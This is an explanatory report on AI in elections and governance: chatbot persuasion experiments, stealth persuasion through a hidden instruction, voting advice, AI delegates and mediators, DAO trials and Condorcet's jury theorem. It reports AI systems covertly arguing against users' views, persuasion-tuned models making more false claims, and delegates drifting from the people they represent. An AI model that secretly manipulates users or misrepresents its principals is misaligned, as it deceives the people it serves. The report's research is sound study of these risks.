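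Training for persuasion also reduced accuracy. The researchers built a second model to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. For the open models they tested, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The scoring model did not measure accuracy, so it could select a reply that was persuasive but false.

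False claims do not seem to have made the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but persuaded people no better. This suggests that a campaign could make its chatbot persuasive without making it dishonest, provided that it checks the claims before they go out. A campaign that optimises only for persuasion would probably spread more false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining all the best settings would move people by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points if they had disagreed at the start. The chatbot would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, which is nearly seven false claims per person, compared with about one under the average setting.

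### AI against debaters and canvassers

A persuasive chatbot may still be no better than a good human campaigner. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared AI systems with humans who had strong reasons to win. The people they tried to persuade, again in the UK, rated one of ten policy statements before and after a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

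The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a second round, 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw which of their conversations had worked and read what the AI would have written in their place.

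| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Elite debaters after coaching, against an AI held to human speed and length | 0.0 |

The bottom row suggests why the AI had an advantage. It normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. The test changed length and speed together, so it can't show how much each contributed, but it does suggest that the AI wins by saying more in the time available and has no special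 insight into the listener.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer several reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim could add a little weight. A longer list is also more likely to contain the one argument that matters to a particular person. A Mill Street resident who doesn't care about air quality may change her mind when she hears that ambulances would get through faster. Or people may treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each item. The data do not distinguish between these explanations.

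The last possibility raises the question of whether making 37 claims in 14 minutes itself bypasses someone's judgement. Participants were poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they felt their partner had lied. But opinions formed without much thought usually fade quickly, and the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the humans'. Making many claims openly is not manipulative in itself, but it becomes so if the operator knows that many of them are false and relies on listeners being unable to check them in time.

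The experiment may exaggerate the AI's advantage over a real campaign. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the humans' messages, but a human campaigner can normally paste in a prepared answer full of statistics. The conversations were also between strangers, and a message from a friend may be more persuasive than any number of facts.

The AI was also better at raising money. In another part of the study, participants could give any amount of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, while the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

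These effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted participants in the policy conversations again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. A campaign using AI conversations would therefore do best to hold them shortly before people vote.

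### Hidden persuasion in ordinary use

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to have a political conversation. Velez and colleagues asked what happens when people use an assistant for their own purposes. They built a chatbot platform with features like those of ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 participants entered one of three groups for eight weeks:

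- The stealth group used an assistant with the secret instruction to argue against their existing view of a universal basic income.
- The control group used the same assistant without the instruction.
- The third group also used the ordinary assistant, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

The researchers measured views with three questions and expressed the results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers are spread. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, while one overt conversation moved them by 0.36. On a proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to shifts in support of 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The stealth estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about zero to 0.069, but even the top of that range is less than a fifth of the overt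 effect.

The obvious explanation is that many people never met the hidden argument. Only 60% of the stealth group had a conversation in which basic income came up. If the other 40% did not move at all, the average effect of 0.034 must have come entirely from the exposed group:

0.60 × effect per exposed person = 0.034

The effect per exposed person is then about 0.057. The overt conversation was 10.6 times as powerful as stealth persuasion across the whole group, and 6.3 times as powerful when only people who encountered the stealth persuasion are counted. Scarce exposure therefore explains a factor of about 1.7, and something else must explain the rest. Velez and colleagues estimate a slightly higher effect per exposed person, 0.068, because they count only conversations in which the assistant argued for its assigned side and allow for those that would have happened without the instruction.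 By that estimate, the overt conversation was still about five times as powerful.

Much of the remainder probably comes from how brief the hidden arguments were. The instruction allowed the assistant to raise basic income once per conversation, in passing. The sentences that mentioned it came to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt chat. If persuasion rose in proportion to the number of words, one passing mention would have an effect of about 0.09, already more than the estimate for an exposed person. A remark on basic income in the middle of advice about a car loan may also get less attention than the same remark in a conversation about basic income. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many hidden arguments as the bottom third, but they were no more persuaded.

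Timing may also explain some of the tenfold gap, which compares a fresh effect with one that had partly faded. The researchers measured the overt effect right after the conversation, whereas a hidden argument could be weeks old by the final survey. Among people with an opening for the topic in the last 24 hours, the stealth effect per exposed person was 0.14, though these people were not a random group. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the first effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the overt effect lasted. If 40% of it survived a month, as in the experiment with 19 models, it would fall to about 0.14, only twice the stealth estimate for an exposed person.

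In a separate test, both models on the platform changed people's views on basic income by more than half a standard deviation when they argued openly, so a weak model was not the cause.

Stealth persuasion was probably easier on basic income than it would be on most issues, because few Americans have fixed views on it and it fits naturally into conversations about work and money. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform and everyday money and work topics in 4.5%, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. A company that secretly wanted to change opinions on abortion would have far fewer openings, and would be trying to persuade people who had made up their minds long ago.

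Paying participants $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations also increased their exposure to the hidden argument. Even so, only a third had encountered it after five weeks, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page to create more openings for it. Participants also knew they were in a study and had consented to the possibility of persuasive content, which may have made stealth persuasion harder. Someone who has used the same assistant for years, and has no reason to suspect it, might be easier to influence.

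Hidden persuasion also had a downside for the platform. People in the stealth group were more likely to feel that the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they used it about as much during the study. These differences were small, about an eighth of a standard deviation. A company that pushed harder would attract more attention, as happened in May 2025 when the chatbot Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball.

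The result is reassuring about adding a restrained instruction to an ordinary assistant. It is less informative about a company that trains a model to persuade, or that slants the model's answers when users bring up politics. An average shift of one percentage point, if it were real, could also decide a close election. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could detect such efforts by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and looking for changes in its answers, since hidden persuasion has to appear somewhere in what it writes.

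### Campaign texts and adverts

Campaigns can start political conversations with voters, and they already send billions of text messages in each US election cycle. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that some campaigns now use AI to hold two-way conversations by text, including an NPR report from July 2026, during the midterm campaign, and a company called Convos's case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. Unlike volunteers, an AI can answer thousands of voters at once at any hour, and text is the format in which it beat the debaters. These reports show that campaigns use the technology, but they don't establish its effect. To measure that, a campaign would have to send AI texts to a random half of its list and compare the two halves.

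Suppose the shopkeepers' association texts all 40,000 people who will vote in the Mill Street referendum. If 2% of them, or 800 people, have a full conversation with its chatbot and one in 20 of those changes sides, the lead changes by 80 votes, because each of the 40 switches takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. That would overturn a lead of 50 votes but not one of 4,000. If the conversations take place a month early and only a third of the effect lasts, the lead changes by only about 27 votes. The reply rate is invented, but it matters as much as the chatbot's persuasiveness, since doubling either one doubles the number of votes that move.

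Adverts reach people who would never answer a text, but those people can't argue back. AI makes adverts cheaper to produce and easier to tailor, but it doesn't remove that limitation. In the experiment with 19 models, a 200-word message written by GPT-4.5 moved readers by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 3.6 points more than that. Tailoring added very little even in conversation. AI may therefore affect the number of adverts and how easily a campaign can fabricate a scene more than it affects how persuasive each advert is.

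Requiring campaigns to label AI texts would help voters know when they are talking to an AI, but it might not make the texts less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect. Velez and colleagues cite work in which people were harder to persuade once they believed a model was politically biased. The label "this assistant works for the shopkeepers' association" would probably help a Mill Street resident more than "this message was written by AI".

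### Chatbots as voting advisers

Voters can also ask a chatbot for help. This is the most hopeful use of conversational AI in elections, because the voter chooses the subject and can ask follow-up questions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Luettgau and others in which conversations with AI increased political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet. A voter with ten minutes to understand a ballot measure may learn more from asking a chatbot about it than from reading a leaflet.

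Few people seem to ask chatbots how to vote. Velez and colleagues report an analysis by Anthropic of 250,000 US conversations with its chatbot Claude in the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the midterms. Of these, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations. But if a service handled a billion conversations a week, 0.01% would be 100,000 requests. The share may differ between chatbots and may rise as election day approaches.

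Chatbots' voting advice has measurable faults. Before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025, the national data protection authority gave four chatbots the views of invented voters and asked which party suited each voter. In more than half the cases, the chatbots put one of two parties first, the radical-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA. They hardly ever recommended some smaller parties, even to voters whose views matched those parties' programmes. A chatbot that makes these errors pushes voters towards the best-known party on their side without being told to.

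A chatbot's accuracy can also depend on which side it is describing. In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for their opponents, although the researchers had told them all to stick to facts. Vargiu and Nai think that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in the models' knowledge. The chatbots in Lin and colleagues' study were advocates, so their error rates do not directly apply to a neutral adviser. But an assistant with the same uneven knowledge could give each candidate equal space and still describe one of them less accurately.

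Campaigns have a reason to make this worse. They use generative engine optimisation, which means writing web pages in the hope that chatbots will repeat them. Velez and colleagues think biased sources could have larger effects than the hidden instruction they used. The voter would have asked the question herself, so she would give the answer her full attention, and the company running the chatbot might not know that anything was wrong.

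### From opinions to votes

None of these experiments measured actual votes; the closest evidence is how participants said they would vote. In the American experiment, the share who said they would vote for Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher among those who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot than among those who had talked to the pro-Trump one. In Poland, the corresponding gaps for a run-off between the two main candidates were 11.4 points for Trzaskowski and 13.3 for Nawrocki. Participants gave these answers minutes after the conversation, before an opposing campaign could reply and without having to go to a polling station.

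Chatbots could also affect a result by changing turnout. The American chatbots raised the stated chance of voting among their own candidate's supporters by a little over 2 points on a 100-point scale. Most participants had already put their chance of voting at 100%, which left little room for an increase. In Canada, the chatbots had no clear effect on turnout intentions overall.

The best evidence about AI's effect on behaviour of any kind comes from petitions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 adults in the UK and had AI models ask them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The researchers counted only people who went to another website, entered a name and email address, and finished signing. A persuasive conversation raised the share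 who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral conversation.

The models and strategies that changed opinions most did not reliably produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first study and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of the eight strategies for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among people who already did. A campaign may therefore need one kind of conversation to win people over and another to get its supporters to act.

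The lack of a correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with only 15 combinations the data are compatible with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a moderate positive one. The data rule out the assumption that a chatbot that shifts opinions twice as much will produce twice as many signatures, and they make it risky to estimate votes from the opinion effects in other experiments. Signing a petition is also much easier than voting. It takes a minute and happens right after the conversation, whereas a voter has to remember an argument for days or weeks and then act on it.

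Researchers could measure turnout directly from state voter files, which record who voted in past elections. Velez and colleagues recruited their participants from these files, so researchers running a similar experiment could check them again after an election. Individual votes are secret, but a campaign could estimate the effect on vote choice by having an AI text voters in randomly chosen precincts and comparing the official results there with those in the other precincts.

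## AI delegates and mediators that speak for people

An AI can also take part in politics by speaking for people. The bus driver who works evenings could send an agent to the Mill Street hearings, and a city could offer every resident one. Whether the agent would represent them depends on more than how accurately it models their views.

### Delegates, trustees and mediators

Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) distinguishes resembling people from acting for them. An assembly can resemble a country as a map does, and representing then means "giving information about the represented". A representative who acts for people needs their authority to commit them and must answer to them afterwards. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, argues that most proposals for AI in democracy offer only resemblance. A model that estimates what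 bus drivers think of the closure gives information about them, whereas an agent acts for a driver if it votes with his permission and answers to him for the vote.

Representatives also differ in how much judgement they use. A delegate follows instructions, while a trustee does what seems best for the people represented, even if they might disagree. If somebody at the hearing proposes moving the driver's stop, a delegate asks the driver, but a trustee weighs the longer walk against the safer street and decides for him.

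Most AI delegates are supposed to follow a person's own views. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) suggests that delegates could eventually vote as the person would after studying the question, which would in effect make them trustees. Their mistakes would also be harder to find, because the driver can tell whether an agent has reported his opinion correctly but can't easily say what he would think after a week of reading traffic studies.

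An AI mediator takes the opinions of a whole group and drafts a text its members can accept, rather than speaking for any one of them. If the draft misstates a member's view, that member can object before it commits them to anything.

### From an interview to a vote

An AI delegate collects a person's views, predicts their position on a new question, debates with other delegates, votes and reports back. It can misrepresent the person at any step. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where agents carry out all of these steps for their users.

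A Habermolt agent interviews its user and saves what seems useful in a text file for every later debate. An interview about buses may reveal nothing about the user's views on shop rents, so the agent has to fill in those views itself. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within a debate were, on a scale where 1 means that software finds no difference in meaning. Opinions written from the saved file alone scored 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent had just interviewed its user on the topic. In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions written from saved files began with the same four words. Longer files did not make opinions more distinctive, and opinions from agents that users ran on other models were just as similar. The models were probably giving their own usual answer where they had too little information about the user. However, only 33 opinions came from topic interviews,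 and people who complete an interview may already have more unusual views.

**Predicting a position.** Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested whether language models could predict the policy preferences of 267 Brazilians, who had chosen between pairs of policies from the two main presidential programmes of 2022. The models learned from half of the participants and predicted the choices of the other half from details such as age, education and political leaning. The best model got 77% right, compared with 50% for guessing. The models were mostly more accurate than simply assuming that people want whatever their preferred candidate proposes. But they were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives, and for people with a college education than for those without.

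Those models dated from 2023 and 2024 and had little information about each person. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, gave a newer model transcripts of interviews with 90 Americans about their lives, the minimum wage and the hiring of foreign workers. The model predicted their positions on policies in those two areas with only 82% accuracy, even though the interviews had covered both subjects.

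Such errors matter less for a group than for a person, because they partly cancel out. In the Brazilian data, the choices of a random 5% of participants explained about 30% of the variation in how popular the policies were. Adding a model's predictions for some of the other participants raised this to about 75%. That might be accurate enough for a pollster, but a resident whose delegate votes the wrong way isn't helped by a neighbour's delegate making the opposite mistake.

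**Debating.** Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, ran 5,947 debates in which AI delegates for invented people divided a budget among four priorities. They measured each person's influence by how closely the final budget matched that person's wishes:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets)

If someone wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settles on 25 for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. They add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

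Delegates had more influence when their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their person's preferred figures. Exaggerating those figures worked less well than stating them honestly. Delegates also had more influence when they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5, while those running on Mistral Large had less influence than the rest. Two residents with equally good arguments could therefore get different results because of their delegates' instructions, the speaking order or the model they could afford.

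Delegates can also give in too easily. In an earlier trial with 1,000 open-ended policy debates, they had agreed by the first point at which the rules let them stop. The researchers switched to budget debates because more money for one priority means less for another. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) cites a study in which debating agents moved towards left-leaning positions even when researchers had given them opposing identities. A conservative's delegate could start by representing that person's views correctly and abandon them during the debate.

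**Voting.** Fulay and colleagues would have a model estimate the probability that each person supports a proposal. The organiser can then round each estimate to a yes or no, or add the probabilities, and the two methods can give different results. Suppose the model estimates a 55% chance that each of 600 residents supports closing Mill Street, and a 10% chance for each of another 400. Rounding gives 600 votes for closure and 400 against, so closure wins. Adding the probabilities gives 600 × 0.55 + 400 × 0.10 = 370 expected supporters out of 1,000, so closure loses.

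Habermolt's agents instead rank a list of proposed statements. When someone adds a statement, the site places it in the middle of every existing ranking. Until an agent next updates its ranking, its user's recorded vote includes a statement that neither the user nor the agent has read.

**Reporting back.** Once a week, Habermolt emails each user about the action by their agent that seems most likely to misrepresent them. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only 8 had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but people who delegate because they lack time will also lack time to check. A correction changes what the agent writes in future but not its earlier opinions on similar questions, so the more active the agent has been, the more old mistakes its user has to find.

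### A delegate that is right 90% of the time

Suppose the driver's delegate casts 100 votes a year and 90 of them match what he would have chosen. Ten of the 100 votes concern bus routes and night shifts, and each of these matters 20 times as much to him as a vote on, say, the name of a park. If all ten mistakes fall on the votes he cares about, the delegate's score weighted by importance is

90 ÷ (90 + 10 × 20) = 31%

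The driver should prefer a delegate that got those ten votes right and only half of the others. Its accuracy would be 55%, but its weighted score would be (45 + 200) ÷ 290, or 84%.

Mistakes may well cluster in this way. A model predicts a person's views best when they match those of similar people, and the driver's strongest views may come from something unusual, such as a route that only he and a few colleagues drive. But people talk most about what matters to them, so a good interview could make the delegate most accurate on those votes. The delegate could also ask which subjects he cares about and consult him before voting on them, which in this example would take ten questions a year and remove every error.

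An AI delegate can match the outcome of most votes and still do poorly on the close ones, as happened in a test on online organisations. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is an online body whose members vote with digital tokens, usually on how to run financial software. *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which an AI voted on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs and matched the final result 92.5% of the time. But most of these votes were lopsided, with an average of 94% of the voting power behind the winner. On the 156 contested proposals, where the winning side had 60% or less, the AI matched the result only 54% of the time. If it had got all of those wrong, its overall score would still have been about 90%.

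Capponi and colleagues suggest that such an AI could stand in for an average voter. However, it was instructed to choose whatever would best serve the DAO's long-term growth. That makes it a trustee for the organisation, and its score doesn't show how well it would follow any one member's wishes.

### Would people accept a delegate?

Anthis and colleagues also tested delegates on 746 American adults, in a study whose hypotheses they had registered in advance. Each participant tried three ways of dividing a budget for AI safety, in random order:

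- In direct discussion, the participant debated with four AI agents that played other people.
- With "pluralistic agents", the researchers' name for AI delegates, an agent interviewed the participant and then debated on their behalf.
- With a single AI, one model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone, using that interview and four mock ones.

Participants compared their satisfaction with the three processes on a scale of 1 to 10, giving direct discussion 7.6, delegates 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. They rated delegates and direct discussion about equally fair. Anthis and colleagues report that delegates closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the fairness gap. The 68% is based on a questionnaire given after each process. The share is a little over half when calculated from the ratings out of 10, and about 40% when calculated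 from ratings given during the process.

None of the three processes let people talk to one another. In "direct discussion", each participant was the only human, and one participant complained that it was hard to keep up with the bots. Participants split evenly when asked to compare delegates with a discussion among humans, which they had not tried. The study supports delegates over a single AI, but it can't show how delegates would compare with a citizens' assembly.

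Participants liked delegation more when their agent was less cooperative, and one participant with a more accommodating agent felt the agent had been "steamrolled". Stubborn agents also had more influence in the simulated debates, so users would probably choose them if a platform let them set how cooperative their agent was. Someone could also deliberately exploit these settings, and 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation.

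### Mediators since the Habermas Machine

Most recent work on AI mediators starts from the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024 and named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public debate. Each member of a group writes an opinion on a question. One language model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how strongly each member would endorse them. The members criticise the chosen draft, and the system revises it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that the researchers tested the system on 5,734 UK residents in April and May 2023.

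According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), just over 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The AI's lead is modest, but even an AI that only matched human mediators could serve thousands of groups at once.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up by several of the original researchers, notes that the first drafts reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, while the revised drafts gave minorities extra weight. This may be because people who dislike a draft have more to say about it. If four residents want Mill Street closed and one does not, the revision will mostly address that one resident's objections. That helps if all five have to live with the text, but it would mislead a council that read the statement as a measure of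 opinion.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites an argument by Volpe that Habermas never treated consensus as the goal of deliberation, so a system that optimises for it may work against his idea of people reasoning freely together. One alternative to a single consensus statement is generative social choice, which Lazar and Manuali (2024) describe in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*. It gives any large enough group with a shared view its own statement. In a test on abortion policy, 84% of participants said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

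Statements that everybody accepts can also be too vague to use. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a consensus text in ten Habermolt debates. The site's own method, in which agents write and rank the statements, represented the agents best, but two AI judges rated its texts only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. Texts from a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. A council can't use "Everyone deserves a safe street" to decide which days the barriers go up, and parties that let an AI draft a coalition agreement need to know who has promised what. It is less clear that being specific reduces support. By one judge's ratings, the specific text represented agents better than a standard summary in only 26% of clear-cut comparisons, and by the other's, in 87%.

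Gudiño-Rosero used AI delegates and a mediator to write statements for political parties. Gudiño-Rosero built delegates for 138 Swiss lawmakers from their votes and speeches between 2003 and 2023, and tested them on 12 proposals that later went to a popular vote. On each proposal, the delegates for a party's lawmakers stated positions that had to match how those lawmakers had voted. A mediator then drafted a party statement and revised it over five rounds. Gudiño-Rosero grouped the lawmakers into factions by their voting records and counted how many factions were represented well by the AI's statement and by the party's press release. The AI's statement clearly covered more factions in 47 of 62 comparisons.

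However, the agents rated these texts, not the lawmakers. The mediator had revised its statement to satisfy those same agents, while the press officers had never seen the agents' criticisms. As a check, Gudiño-Rosero compared the agents' ratings of press releases with ratings based on the same lawmakers' speeches. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of ratings rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

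| Party | AI statement covered more factions | Correlation with speeches |
|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 0.54 |
| FDP.The Liberals | 9 of 10 | 0.43 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 0.25 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 | 0.22 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 | not reported |

The Centre has one of the best results in the table, but this means little because the party's agents tracked their lawmakers poorly. Parties also write press releases to persuade voters and show unity, and a text that presents every faction's concerns as one shared position may hide disagreements that voters would want to know about. Gudiño-Rosero's thesis also examines how participants can word their contributions to steer the consensus that an AI writes.

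### Shareholder meetings and token votes

Companies and online organisations can try AI delegates with less at stake than in a national election. Many people own shares through funds whose managers vote on their behalf. Some managers now let investors choose from a list of ready-made voting policies, but only 2% of eligible investors joined a pilot by the fund company Vanguard. Fulay and colleagues propose giving each investor an AI representative trained on their views and weighted by their share of the fund's money. The fund could then cast all its votes with the majority or split them in proportion to the representatives' weighted votes.

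This is still a proposal. Fulay and colleagues call AI representatives "incorruptible", but the arrests at the agency behind Albania's Diella are a reminder that the people who run a system can be corrupt. They acknowledge that investors who delegate everything may lose what interest they had.

DAOs have gone further. Arbitrum, which governs a network for cryptocurrency transactions, lent a project called Event Horizon the voting power of 7 million tokens for a year. Event Horizon's *The mission* describes the project's aim as "enfranchising the tens of thousands of small voters". But the blog post *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* puts turnout at 10 to 15 people per proposal, against a target of 2,625 participants.

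Event Horizon then gave each voter an AI "consul". The voter described in general terms what they wanted, and the consul sent them reports and voted accordingly until told otherwise. Votes per proposal rose to between 80 and 90, but the consuls cast them.

In May 2025 Arbitrum's members debated whether to keep lending the tokens. The *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* offered them a choice between changing nothing, cutting the loan to 100,000 tokens and ending it. One participant voted to end it because the members had never approved the switch to AI. Another complained that nobody could tell how the agents decided or where to find their voting record, but added that the project had done no harm in nearly a year. The loan expired around September 2025, and the members did not renew it.

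The company x23.ai, which used AI to summarise proposals for 29 DAOs, also shut down that month because it could not make the service profitable. These closures are weak evidence about whether an AI can represent someone accurately. Even if Event Horizon's consuls followed their users' wishes perfectly, the project lacked authority from the members whose tokens it was using.

### The case for personal political proxies

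Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders make the broadest case for AI delegates in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025). They argue that representatives exist because citizens can't all meet to make decisions, and that representatives learn very little from an election about what voters want. Voters can only answer yes or no to a ballot measure, so a popular idea can fail because of its wording and then wait years for another chance. A proxy that knew a voter's preferences could help with hundreds of questions and ask the voter whenever it was unsure. More speculatively, millions of proxies could form a legislature that debates and votes on laws.

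They also expect proxies to make politics more equal. Poorer citizens vote less often, and a minority spread across many districts may never elect anyone. If everybody had an equally good proxy, these groups would have more influence. Proxies could also speak for children or future generations, though nobody could ask future generations whether their proxy was right.

*One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes that each citizen's AI agent vote on every law. Schneier and Sanders are more cautious. They warn that a proxy might misread its owner, favour the company that built it or be hacked. For now, they want AI to help people take part themselves.

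One objection is that people form their opinions by arguing, listening and having to defend a position, so a machine can't simply collect those opinions beforehand. Schneier and Sanders themselves worry that proxies would let this ability wither. The study of 746 people offers a little evidence that being represented doesn't stop people from changing their views. Participants changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after delegation. But people often give different answers when asked twice, and the study had no group that simply answered again. The participants had also just been interviewed, unlike someone whose proxy votes every week without them seeing it.

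AI can also give people practice drafting policy instead of replacing them. Ravi and colleagues had 44 students draft policies and watch how predicted support changed. Students who could also hear interviewees explain their views reported understanding other perspectives better, and their drafts acknowledged more perspectives.

Defenders of proxies can reply that most citizens already take no part in most decisions, as the turnout at Vanguard and Arbitrum suggests. A proxy takes less away from someone who would otherwise be silent than from someone who would have attended a town meeting. Lazar and Manuali would still keep language models out of formal decisions. They argue that where people disagree deeply and have unequal power, a fair and transparent procedure is needed to reconcile them. By that reasoning, a city would owe the losing side a vote even if it could perfectly predict the result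 of the Mill Street referendum.

If delegates are more accurate for some people than for others, they give their owners unequal influence. On a yes-or-no question, a delegate that is right with probability *p* adds an average of *p* votes to its owner's side and 1 − *p* to the other, a net gain of 2*p* − 1. The owner effectively has 0.8 of a vote at 90% accuracy, but only 0.4 at 70%. Suppose that 12,000 residents want Mill Street open and have delegates that are right 70% of the time, while 10,000 want it closed and have delegates that are right 90% of the time. On average, the delegates cast 8,400 + 1,000 = 9,400 votes for the open street and 3,600 + 9,000 = 12,600 for closure. The minority wins even though every resident's delegate votes. The Brazilian models were less accurate for conservatives and for people without a college education, so delegates could give these groups less influence.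 Delegates that share a model may also make the same mistakes.

Whoever runs the delegates would also gain power, because they decide what a delegate does when its owner's wishes are unclear. Suppose that 5,000 of the 40,000 delegates in a referendum can't determine what their owners want, and that those owners are evenly split. If the operator's default sends all 5,000 votes to one side, the lead changes by 5,000 votes, enough to overturn the 4,000-vote margin in the earlier Mill Street referendum. Each owner would see at most one wrong guess.

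The operator would also hold a file on every citizen's political views. Lavi replies that people have come to care less about political privacy and would need it less once power was widely shared. But a secret ballot also protects voters from employers and relatives, who could demand to see a delegate's record. Lavi thinks the most serious obstacle is that the leaders who would have to set up such a system would lose power by doing so. A government that kept control of the defaults would lose much less.

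## Majority votes when many voters rely on the same AI

AI delegates that share a model may make the same mistakes, and so may voters who ask the same chatbot for advice. Thousands of unrelated mistakes can cancel out in a large vote, but the same mistake made by thousands of voters cannot, because it pushes all their votes in the same direction.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, showed that a majority can be far more reliable than any of its members. Suppose that residents vote on whether closing Mill Street would reduce injuries, a question with a correct answer. Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that:

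- there are two options, and one of them is correct
- every voter has the same probability *p* of choosing the correct one, and *p* is greater than one half
- the voters' errors are independent, so one voter's mistake gives no information about whether another voter is also mistaken.

For an odd number of voters *n*, the probability of a correct majority is

P = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed over *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

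Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*, so each term is the probability that exactly *k* voters are right. If three voters are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right about 65% of the time. With 101 such voters, it is right about 98% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as the electorate grows. If *p* is below one half, the majority in a large electorate is almost always wrong.

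The majority is right more often than a single voter because the voters make their mistakes independently. On average, 60% of the 101 voters are right. Unrelated mistakes mostly cancel out, so that share typically varies by only about 5 points and rarely falls below half. If all 101 copied one neighbour, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the majority would be right only as often as the neighbour.

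A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but it doesn't guarantee that the votes are independent. Voters who share evidence or ways of thinking still tend to be right or wrong together, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains.

### The effective number of voters

Correlated errors are mistakes that voters tend to make together because of a shared source. The correlation between two voters' errors, γ, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the voters always err together. If each voter is wrong 40% of the time, two voters are both wrong 16% of the time when their errors are independent and 18.4% of the time when γ = 0.1.

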